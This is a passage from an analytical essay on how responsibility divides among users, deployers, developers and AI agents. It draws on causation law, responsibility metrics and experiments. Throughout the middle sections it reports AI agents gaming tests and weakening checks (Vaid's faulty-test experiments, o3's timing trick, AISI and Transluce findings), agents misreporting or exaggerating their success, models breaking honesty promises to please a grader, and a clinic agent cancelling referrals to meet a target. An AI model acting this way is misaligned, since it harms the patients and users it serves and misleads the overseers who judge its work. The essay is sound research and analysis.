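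A choice made in ignorance is different. The Court of Appeal's *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026) records an example that defence counsel had accepted earlier in the case. A man encourages a weak swimmer to go into the sea and promises to rescue him if he gets into trouble, but intends to let him drown. The swimmer enters the water voluntarily but doesn't know how dangerous it is, so the man who encouraged him may be guilty of killing him. The poisoned sugar is a simpler case of the same kind, since the waiter knows even less than the swimmer.

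According to the legal scholar Glanville Williams, the second person takes over responsibility only if they are old enough to be responsible, of sound mind, fully aware of what they are doing and free of pressure created by the first person. An AI agent's choice of means does not meet this description. The rule exists to respect the decisions of autonomous adults, and no court treats software as one. The formula the House of Lords quoted also excludes a second person who acts in concert with the first, and an agent pursuing the manager's target is at least doing something similar.

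That settles the matter only as long as nobody counts software as a person, and the rule does not always hold even for people. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) points to cases where a police officer shoots at a suspect who is using a hostage as a shield and kills the hostage. The officer fires deliberately and knowingly, yet courts still treat the suspect as a cause of the death. In a 2018 case, a woman had thrown acid over a former lover. After months of worsening pain, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it was legal, and doctors carried it out. Both his request and the doctors' decision were carefully considered, and the trial judge thought that this ruled out murder. The Court of Appeal disagreed and left the question to the jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent.

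A better test, according to the article, comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The more predictable the second person's behaviour, the less it separates the first person from the result. Behaviour can be predictable because most people would react that way, or because the first person knows something particular about the second. Feinberg also asks how strongly the first person pushed the second. If it took extreme suffering to make a resilient man want to die, his decision belongs partly to whoever caused the suffering. The first person also stays responsible for a result they intended, even if it came about in a surprising way.

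Feinberg's test is more useful for AI agents because it works without a ruling on whether software chooses freely. If the manager knew that the clinic's agent had previously deleted records to meet a target, the cancellations were expectable and are still attributable to the manager. They are also still attributable to the developer if its own tests had shown the same behaviour. A manager with no such warning can more plausibly say that the agent's choice was a surprise, but this becomes less plausible with every published report of agents taking shortcuts. The test favours principals who avoid finding out how their agents behave, though a court can reduce this advantage by asking what the principal should have expected.

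### Degrees of responsibility

Neither test measures how much one party among several contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a numerical measure. Their opening example is an election won by 6 votes to 5, in which each of the winner's supporters could have changed the result. If the candidate had won 11–0, nobody could have changed the result alone, but it would be strange to say that no vote contributed.

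Their solution is to count the other changes needed before the outcome turns on the party in question. If k is the smallest such number, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k).

A party that is not a cause scores 0. In the 11–0 election, five other supporters of the winner would have to switch sides before one more switch changed the result, so each supporter scores 1/6. In the 6–5 election, one switch is enough, so each of the winner's six supporters scores 1.

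Suppose a company releases a software update if at least two of three checkers approve it. All three approve, and the update wipes customers' files. No checker could have stopped the release by refusing alone. But if one had refused, either of the other two could have stopped it by refusing too, so k is 1 and each checker scores 1/2.

Suppose a company runs 100 identical copies of an AI agent, and each sends a command to delete a shared database. Any one of the commands would have been enough to delete it. One copy's choice would have mattered only if the other 99 had not sent the command, so each copy scores 1/100. The engineer who set the policy that all the copies follow scores 1, because a different policy alone would have saved the database.

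The figure of 1/100 depends on treating the copies' choices as separate. If the model also includes the shared policy, a single change to that policy stops the other 99 copies from sending the command. The outcome then depends on whether the remaining copy sends it anyway, so k is 1 and each copy's score is 1/2.

| Case | Party | Other changes needed (k) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkers approve, two suffice | Each checker | 1 | 1/2 |
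| Only two checkers approve | Each of those two | 0 | 1 |
| 100 copies with separate choices | Each copy | 99 | 1/100 |
| 100 copies with the shared policy in the model | Each copy | 1 | 1/2 |
| The same model | Whoever set the policy | 0 | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern also let the analyst exclude unreasonable possibilities. If a copy could never depart from its policy, the possibility that gave it a score of 1/2 is excluded, so the copy is no longer a cause and scores 0. The engineer still scores 1, which is some reason to trust the engineer's score more than the copies' scores.

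The number measures how close the outcome came to depending on one party. Engineers can use it to find weak points, since if a component scores 1, nothing else would have made up for its failure. It would be a perverse measure of fault, because if two careless checkers bring in a third who is just as careless, their own scores fall from 1 to 1/2.

The score is also not a share of the responsibility, since the three checkers' scores add up to one and a half. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) identifies a related weakness, which appears under a different release rule. Suppose an update goes out if the head of security approves or if both of her deputies do, and all three approve. Each of them scores 1/2, even though stopping the update would have required the head's refusal but only one deputy's. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among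 the members of a group, gives the head 2/3 and each deputy 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which depends on what a party believed before acting. It is the average of the party's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the party thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten, one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman who had it scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. A checker who thought it equally likely that one or both colleagues would approve a dangerous update has a degree of blame of (½ × 1) + (½ × ½) = 3/4. If the checker was sure that the update was harmless, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer could answer that the checker should have known better, and recalculate the degree of blame from the beliefs a competent checker would have had.

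Even this score falls short of blame in the ordinary sense, because its definitions deliberately leave out what the parties intended and what else they could have done. President Truman scores above zero for the deaths at Hiroshima, but whether he acted wrongly depends on his alternatives. Dastani and Yazdanpanah compare the measure with an account by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who require a causal link, an autonomous agent that can tell right from wrong, and a reasonable opportunity for that agent to have acted differently. The score bears only on the causal link. It does seem to match something in everyday judgement, since *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) cites evidence that people allocate responsibility in a broadly similar pattern.

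### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to ask what each official had contributed and what excuse each one had. He rejected the easy answers of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole.

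If the developer's model, the clinic's grant of access, the manager's target or the agent's edits had been missing, the patients would have kept their referrals. Each of the four was necessary, so they all score 1, but Thompson's questions can be used to rank them. The manager could have asked to see the agent's proposed changes first, which might have taken five minutes. The developer had never heard of the clinic, but could have trained the model to ask before removing anyone from a list.

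If a rival would have sold the same product had the developer not done so, as suppliers often say, that might halve the developer's degree of responsibility, but it would not reduce it to zero. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1 if the analyst holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and 1/2 if the analyst thinks it unreasonable to imagine Billy, who never misses, throwing and missing.

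Chains can also form through authorisation. A legislature acts for citizens and gives some of its work to committees, and Ludwig treats what the committees do in their official roles as partly the citizens' doing. An AI agent that passes part of its task to a second agent might fit this pattern if it had the authority to do so. But agents also influence other agents they have no authority over, and authorisation does not explain those cases.

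*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and would reject correct code. The instructions forbade writing code to get past the faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model and working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty.

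Vaid traced those first cheats to one sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions: code would count as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents given an empty record without it. Whoever writes such a sentence is describing a procedure and has not asked anyone to cheat.

Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's rate from 9% to 86%, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. The deployer's choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the teammate's example. The ranking of models may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more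 often than an OpenAI model did.

Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds, instead of 30%. On a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

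The evidence is strongest where Vaid changed only one line, as with the "accepted" label. It is weaker on how often cheating starts, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The two legal tests give different answers about these results. Each cheating agent wrote its own code, so a rule that looks only at the last actor would attribute each cheat to the agent that wrote it. Under Feinberg's test, the cheat is still attributed to whoever set up a system that accepted the first one, because an agent that copies an accepted cheat 94% of the time is behaving very predictably, and a deployer who has read these results would find it hard to claim otherwise.

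### How observers assign cause and blame

People who delegate a decision may hope that others will blame the delegate. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in 2012 in a laboratory game played for money. One player could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one that favoured the chooser and a second player at the expense of the others, or leave the choice to the second player. The others could then pay to punish. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, the punishment fell mainly on the second player rather than the first. Bartling and Fischbacher also found that avoiding punishment was a powerful motive for delegating.

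The delegate in that game was a person with money to lose. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied cases where the delegate is an AI system. Participants in the UK and the US read a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts, then rated each party from 0 to 100. In the first version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money and the system decides to hack. In the third, the system itself adopts the goal of gaining power and decides to hack.

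| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the means | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The large drop in blame, from 87 to 50, is between the first version and the second. Once the system has chosen the means, it makes almost no difference to the ratings whether it also chose the goal. But in the second version the user stops asking for a crime as well as no longer specifying the method, so the drop can't all be due to delegation. Bartling and Fischbacher's game isolates delegation better, because a player could delegate while hoping for the unfair result.

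Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When an AI system told a person to make money by hacking and the person did it, blame averaged about 87 for the person and 57 for the system. When the system only told the person to make money and the hacking was the person's own idea, blame averaged about 94 for the person and 25 for the system. A human who set an innocent goal for a machine got twice as much blame as a machine that set the same goal for a human. Participants seem to have thought that people can refuse instructions in a way that software cannot.

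Another study added a developer, who had skipped security tests in one version and had seen the danger but released the system anyway in another. Participants rated the developer as a major cause of the outcome in both. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but barely changed those of the AI system. Blame shifted between the humans even though the scales were separate and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

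In the last study, the story described the AI system as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 and their causal rating from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing. Part of the drop may come from comparing separate groups of participants, since those who read the two-part story were nearly eight years older on average. If the effect is real, a company could reduce the blame on its customers just by describing its product in more detail.

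## Preference: whose wants the system serves

The clinic's manager wanted patients to see a specialist sooner. The two cancellations lowered the average wait without getting anyone to a specialist, so the agent met the target and still failed the manager. The target was the manager's attempt to put that want into words. Those words then had to be turned into a calculation that could direct a system whose behavior someone else had shaped through training.

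### From a want to an objective

A principal has a goal, which is the result they want, and gives an instruction that expresses some of it. Somebody then picks a score to measure how well the work went. The objective is what the system actually pursues, and it may not match the goal, the instruction or the score. A man salting his own soup doesn't need these distinctions, because he stops when it tastes right. At the clinic, however, each step from goal to objective loses some of what the principal wanted.

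| Step | At the clinic | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager wants | Patients get the care they need, sooner | Nothing yet |
| What the manager says | Bring the average wait below 14 days | That the patients should get care |
| What the score measures | The average wait of patients still on the list | Everyone who has left the list, treated or not |
| What the system has learned to pursue | Perhaps, getting its tasks marked as complete | The patients and the clinic |

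The manager left out something that seemed too obvious to mention. Then somebody turned "average wait" into a formula that ignores anyone who has left the list. Programmers have the same problem with automatic tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code for real software projects often passed every test but very rarely passed human review. The reviewers evidently wanted things that the tests did not measure.

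The last loss happens in training. Developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, which strengthens whatever earned the score, including behaviour nobody intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts how OpenAI tried to give its models a "Nerdy" personality. The scoring system happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins, so the models learned to bring them up, though no user had asked for them. OpenAI then trained newer models on such answers. Rogero also describes an image classifier for pneumonia that learned to recognise scans from hospitals with many pneumonia cases and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

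Different people are responsible for these losses. The manager could have prevented the first by writing one more sentence, and whoever wrote the formula could have prevented the second by counting cancelled patients. Neither could have done much about the third, which happened at the developer before the clinic bought the system.

### What an instruction leaves out

A manager can always find another sentence to add to a system's instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the gap between an AI system's score and what people value with the gaps that economists and lawyers study in contracts. A contract without gaps would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), which builds on that argument, calls this a complete contingent contract and notes that attempts to write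 one become complex and strange. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts about each patient matter, such as whether the condition is urgent and whether the patient has moved away. Those facts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, and the manager would need an instruction for each.

People manage with incomplete contracts because they fill the gaps with knowledge and norms from outside the contract. A new receptionist given the same target would have known that patients on a referral list are waiting for treatment, that her colleagues would be appalled if she dropped two of them, and that she could lose her job. Courts similarly read into a contract terms that any reasonable party would have accepted. An optimisation system with only a score can't fill the gaps this way, so it gives no weight to whatever the score omits.

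Strong incentives make the gaps more dangerous. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if a principal can measure only one part of a job, paying heavily for that part draws effort away from the rest, and a flat salary may work better. A teacher with a large bonus for test scores, for example, has less reason to spend an hour with an unhappy child. An optimisation system is a more extreme case because it responds only to the objective it is scored on.

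Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could, as people do, connect an incomplete instruction to the norms around it. Part of that problem now looks much easier than it did in 2018. Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, and a current model can usually explain why nobody should cancel a referral just to improve an average. It is less clear whether being able to explain this affects what the model does when cancelling would improve its score.

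Principals also care about how a goal is achieved, which a target does not specify. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students gave a general-purpose AI agent wide latitude on advice and low-stakes work but wanted to confirm anything irreversible or visible to other people. When they regretted delegating, they objected to actions they had not authorised rather than to incorrect output.

### Users, deployers and developers

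An agent often has to serve several parties who want different things. Suppose one of the two patients asks the clinic's agent by chat whether her referral is still open. She wants the truth, but the clinic, as deployer, may want fewer complaints, and the developer may have trained the model to earn high satisfaction ratings. A vague, soothing answer would briefly suit both the clinic and the developer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield include the designer, the user and others the system affects among the people whose values a score can misrepresent, so this patient would count even if she had never messaged the agent.

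The developer and the deployer have an advantage in these conflicts because they set their rules in advance, through training and standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. If the agent misleads the patient because those rules put the clinic's convenience first, whoever chose that priority is at fault, even if the clinic's manager never wanted anybody misled.

Even one principal may want incompatible things. Schrage's *Whose Ally Is ‘Your’ Agent?* draws on economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 idea that a person's present and future selves act like players with competing interests. A finance chief might tell an agent to flag any supplier renewal above a 5% threshold, then at 11 p.m. tell it to push one through anyway. Schrage would have the agent record the conflict and bring it back for a decision. Without a written charter for handling such conflicts, he argues, an agent inherits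 whatever objective its platform optimises. Schrage offers no data, and the late-night decision is not always the worse one, since the finance chief may have learned something since the morning. But the example shows that an agent can do what a user wants at the time and still not do what the user wants the next day.

### Goals and planning in separate systems

Some researchers divide agency into four parts: a goal, the ability to plan, awareness of the situation and the power to act. One person usually has all four, but different parties can supply them. For example, a management consultant plans and the client acts, while an executor carries out the wishes of someone who has died. At the clinic, the manager set the goal, the developer's model produced the plan, the referral database provided most of the awareness, and the clinic's permissions provided the power to act.

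If the parts can be separated, a system could supply good plans without having goals, and the only wants involved would be human ones. The clinic could use such a planner and leave the permission to edit referrals with a clerk, who would see the planner's proposal to cancel two referrals before either was cancelled. Engineers could also test each part separately, which is harder when one model does everything.

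However, separated parts may work less well. Planning well includes deciding what to find out, which depends on the goal. A planner that had only the target would have no reason to look up whether the two patients still needed care, so the clerk would receive a proposal without the most important fact. A clerk who has to approve 300 edits a day will also stop reading them. Large bureaucracies have both problems.

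It is also unclear whether a planner can be free of goals. Training it to plan well means scoring its plans, and it may learn to pursue high scores as a goal in itself.

### Pursuing the score

During training, an automated process called a grader scores much of a model's work. A model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what users want, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that preferred a certain style of code and users who preferred the opposite. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. They then compared how often each copy wrote in that style:

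gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the users prefer it.

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training, using trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whether the other party was the users or OpenAI's leadership. Training had much less effect when the conflict did not involve the grader.

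They also tested a more serious conflict, in which the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and had to break the promise to finish its task. A late version broke it 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, but only 9% of the time if it believed the reverse. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. None of these versions had gone through safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. But they suggest that training for ability can, as a side effect, teach a model to put the grader's preferences first.

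A grader is a program and has no preferences, so a model that follows it against the wishes of users and developers serves nobody's preferences. But the developer built the grader and has far more control over the problem than a user who types in a request.

The released o3 also pursued high scores in ways its users would not have endorsed. In one task in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the model had to write fast code. It found the correct answer that the testing software had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably called its shortcuts acceptable.

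Clearer instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating in METR's tests. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original wording, 70% when asked not to "reward hack" (earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend), and 95% when asked to use only the methods the designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, too few for the differences to mean much, but o3 planned to cheat in most runs whatever the wording. On a broad set of other tasks, cheating occurred in only 0.7% of runs. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, although they were paid more for higher scores.

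Newer models cheat too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity tests of models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so o3's ten straight "no" answers should not be generalised to all cheating by AI systems.

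Agents also behave this way outside tests. Rogero cites an analysis by the research group Transluce, which found that coding agents in real sessions often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. The worst known incident, however, began with a test, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, apparently to improve their results.

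Cheating does not seem to be an unavoidable result of training, because models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), an experiment with teams of AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and GPT-5.6 Sol always did, whatever their teammates did. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 45% of the time with an honest teammate and 98% of the time with a dishonest one. As in Vaid's experiments, much depends on which model the deployer picks.

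### What people ask machines to do

The clinic's manager would have been upset to learn about the cancellations. Other principals might be pleased with such a result, as long as they never had to ask for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested how the form of an instruction affects what people request. Their paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), reports 13 experiments.

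In the first two studies, participants in the US saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some made the reports themselves, and others passed the job to a simple program in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each face of the die, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". They could train the program on one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. Or they could set a seven-step dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

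| How people reported | Participants (study 1, study 2) | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | 152, 205 | About 95% |
| By writing rules | 142, 104 | About 75% |
| By choosing training examples | 150, 103 | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | 153, 99 | About 15% |

The first study assigned each of its 597 participants a method. The second let its 801 participants decide whether to delegate, and for the three delegation groups the table counts only those who did. The results were almost the same, so the pattern does not depend on dishonest people choosing to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute it to the moral discomfort of asking for a lie. Someone can turn a dial towards profit without spelling out the lie, as they would have to when writing "if the roll is 1, report 6".

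The figure for the dial looks worse than it is, because only one of the seven settings counted as honest. People choosing at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, about the share observed. But the choices weren't random. At least a third of those who cheated, or about 28% of everyone in the group, chose maximum profit, which is twice what chance would produce. The effect also appeared with new labels on the dial and in a comparison of the reported numbers themselves. The dial seems to have made people much more willing to cheat a little and somewhat more willing to cheat as much as possible. Some may also have thought that any setting the experimenters offered was allowed.

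Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, and the results for such instructions are milder. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with written rules, with no reliable difference between those for humans and those for machines.

In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it as a tax that went to the Red Cross. The 695 whose instructions the researchers analysed intended a machine to declare 83% of their income on average and a human to declare 85%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and outside raters who read the instructions noticed none. Participants therefore asked for little or no more dishonesty when they instructed a machine in plain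 words than when they instructed a person.

Human and machine delegates differed more in their compliance than in the requests they received. The researchers recruited 975 people to carry out the die-roll instructions and 869 to carry out the tax instructions, and paid them for matching the principal's intent. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the paper, people complied with fully dishonest requests 42% of the time in the die-roll study, compared with 93% for machines. In the tax study, the figures were 26% for people and 61% for machines.

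In the tax study, people were no more likely than machines to refuse outright when asked to hide all the income. Both declared everything 35% of the time. But 39% of the people hid only part of the income, compared with 4% of the machines. Many of the human delegates seem to have looked for a compromise between their principal and the Red Cross.

Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings. General reminders about honesty worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. A dishonest user is unlikely to add such a ban, and a developer cannot write one for every task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026. The findings about human principals should stay relevant for longer. No independent team appears to have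 replicated them yet, although the second study closely repeated the first.

The effect also occurs without machines. In a 2010 experiment by John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber, people shared much less money with a stranger when they hired someone else to decide the amount, and the stranger often got almost nothing. The principals never had to ask for selfishness, because they could keep hiring agents who shared little. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues similarly found that principals who chose delegates by their past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Hamman's principals had to find a person willing to be selfish for them, which is unnecessary when delegating to software.

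### Choosing not to know

Someone who sets the dial to profit can say that they never told the machine to lie. Observers seem to blame users less when the machine chose the means, but they may be too lenient. The excuse is especially weak in the die-roll game, where the rolls were fixed and pay depended only on the reports, so false reports were the only way to earn more. Participants who chose maximum profit did not know which rolls the program would misreport, but they had every reason to know that it would misreport some.

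People also choose not to learn how their decisions affect others. In a 2007 experiment by the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, players could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the even split. In another version, players did not know which option was better for the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button. Nearly half did not click, and most of them took the $6.

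Suppose the clinic's software has a button that shows the agent's proposed edits. One manager presses it, sees the two cancellations and approves them. Another suspects something like this and deliberately doesn't press it. In her defence, the second manager never looked at two names and decided those people could go without care, and she might have stopped the cancellations if she had seen them. But she avoided looking because she might then have had to stop them, and nobody else was in a position to protect the patients.

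The philosopher Holly Smith called the earlier failure in such cases a "benighting act", meaning the act or omission that leaves a person ignorant. If the second manager is to blame only for that act, her offence is failing to press a button, which sounds minor. She may be as much to blame as the first manager if blame extends to what followed. The legal philosopher Alexander Sarch takes the middle position that the wilfully ignorant are sometimes as culpable as those who know, depending on how seriously they failed in their duty to find out.

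Sarch's position suits delegation best because principals differ widely in what they suspect and how much work it would take to check. A manager who saw the agent delete records last month and has two edits to review is nearly as blameworthy as one who knew, but a manager with 400 edits a day and no warning signs is not. Ignorance is harder to excuse with AI agents in one respect, because an agent can list its planned steps in seconds, while an employee might resent being asked. But AISI found that models do not reliably admit to cheating, so a manager who asks the agent whether it plans anything improper and believes the answer may be diligent but still wrong.

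A highly personalised agent might make its user feel more responsible. The participants who set the dial used a generic program they had first encountered minutes earlier. An agent that has worked for a woman for two years, writes in her style and has a record of which bills she pays late may seem more like an extension of herself, and she may be ashamed of what it does in her name. She would also find it harder to say that its behaviour surprised her. Köbis and colleagues did not test this, and she could instead feel less responsible if she comes to think of the agent as a colleague with its own character.

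Whose wants an agent serves also depends on what it has learned from. Schrage describes a finance chief who clears 17 of an agent's recommendations after midnight, approving almost all of them so she can get to bed. An agent that learned her preferences from nights like that would serve her wish for an empty queue, and she might not recognise its choices as her own.

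## Competence: skill at the task and the capacity to answer for it

The clinic's agent found the two relevant records, got the arithmetic right and damaged nothing else in the database. A clerk who did the same would have shown some skill but terrible judgement. Philosophers call the ability to recognise moral and legal reasons and act on them "normative competence", and many hold that nobody deserves blame without it.

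People can have skill without normative competence, or the reverse. A burglar may be as good with locks as a locksmith, and an honest apprentice may still be unable to open a door. But human training often teaches both. A student nurse learns how to give an injection and when to refuse to give one, usually from the same teachers, so a nursing licence is some evidence of both abilities. Test scores for AI systems are mostly evidence of skill. A system could have a time horizon of several days on METR's measure and still cancel referrals to improve an average. Greater skill also makes bad judgement more dangerous, since an agent that couldn't operate the database couldn't have removed the two patients from the list.

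### Recognising reasons and acting on them

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) develop an influential account of the control that responsibility requires. They look at the mechanism that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible compulsion. A person has "guidance control" of the action if the mechanism is the person's own and responds to reasons. They test whether it responds by considering how the same mechanism would operate if there were a good reason to act differently.

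It is harder to say how responsive the mechanism has to be. If it had to respond to every good reason, a man who goes to the pub when he knows he should be working would escape blame, because he saw the reason to work and didn't act on it. But responding to a single reason is too low a standard. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* describes a shoplifter who meets it but does not seem responsible. Suppose he would ignore the law, the shopkeeper's distress and a watching policeman, but would put the goods back if the loudspeakers played a waltz. He responds to a reason, but nobody could make sense of the pattern in his responses.

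Fischer and Ravizza solve this by splitting responsiveness into two abilities. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and they require a lot of it. The person must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Reactivity is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises, and for this they require only a single possible case. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one good reason can react to any. On their view, the man in the pub could have stayed at his desk out of duty, because he would have stayed for a large enough bonus.

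The philosopher Alfred Mele doubts this. A man with a severe fear of leaving his house might run out if it caught fire, but it doesn't follow that he could go next door for his daughter's wedding. Other critics object to the standard for receptivity. Someone could recognise many reasons, including moral ones, but be unable to see the one that mattered. Under the account, he would still be responsible for ignoring it.

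### The dictator's son

Wolf (1987) invented the best-known case of such blindness in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, who keeps the boy at his side and teaches him to rule. As an adult, JoJo sends people to prison or to the torture chamber on a whim. Nobody forces him, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person. Theories that hold people responsible for whatever expresses their deepest values therefore imply that JoJo is responsible. Wolf thinks he is not, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She adds a condition that she calls sanity, and she concludes that many slaveholders and Nazis were not fully responsible either.

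Wolf expected readers to share her view of JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested this by asking American students to rate his blameworthiness from 1 to 7. One group of 30 read about a cruel dictator whose childhood was not described, and gave him an average of 5.8. Another 30 read a version close to Wolf's and gave JoJo 4.77, and none thought him entirely blameless. A third group, who read that JoJo had spent a year abroad at 21 and had seen leaders treat their people with respect, gave him 4.93, which is not reliably different from 4.77. Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge that the survey was small enough to miss a modest effect, but it shows that Wolf's intuition is far from universal.

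They suggest that the students distinguished between not knowing something and being unable to know it. JoJo doesn't know that cruelty is wrong, but he may have had chances to work it out. On their account, the harder it would have been for him to learn this, the less he is to blame.

### Expert systems that are unreliable about norms

Like JoJo, a trained AI system did not choose the process that formed whatever values it has. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested had learned to put a grader's preferences first, much as JoJo learned to admire his father. But unlike JoJo, who cannot see what is wrong with torture, current models can usually explain what is wrong with their shortcuts. When METR asked about its timing trick, even o3 answered that the trick was not what the user had intended.

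In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, o3 was receptive to the reason but did not react to it. The same is true of the man in the pub, whom they hold responsible. Current systems can also easily meet their low standard for reactivity. Fewer of Vaid's agents cheated after honest agents posted warnings, and the models that Köbis and colleagues tested lied less when users explicitly forbade it. So some models arguably meet a standard of responsiveness to reasons that philosophers wrote for people.

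There are two obstacles to calling these models responsible. First, the account tests the mechanism that actually produced the act, and a model that condemns cheating when a researcher asks but cheats while working may be using different processes for the answer and the work. Second, AISI found that models often did not describe their own cheating as wrong, which suggests that their recognition of wrongdoing is inconsistent.

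The other is ownership. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make a mechanism their own by coming to see themselves as fair targets of praise and blame, which normally happens as they grow up. A model can easily produce the sentence "I accept the blame", but whether it accepts anything by doing so depends on the same dispute between Dennett and Shanahan over machine intentions.

In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook suggests rating systems on eight dimensions of agency instead of asking whether they are agents. By Crook's rough estimates, a video recommender scores high on pursuing a goal and very low on reflecting about goals and reasons. An agent that considers in writing whether an action would be cheating reflects more than a recommender, at least on the surface, but the general pattern of strong goal pursuit and weak reflection fits the clinic's agent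 well.

### When the delegate knows more than the principal

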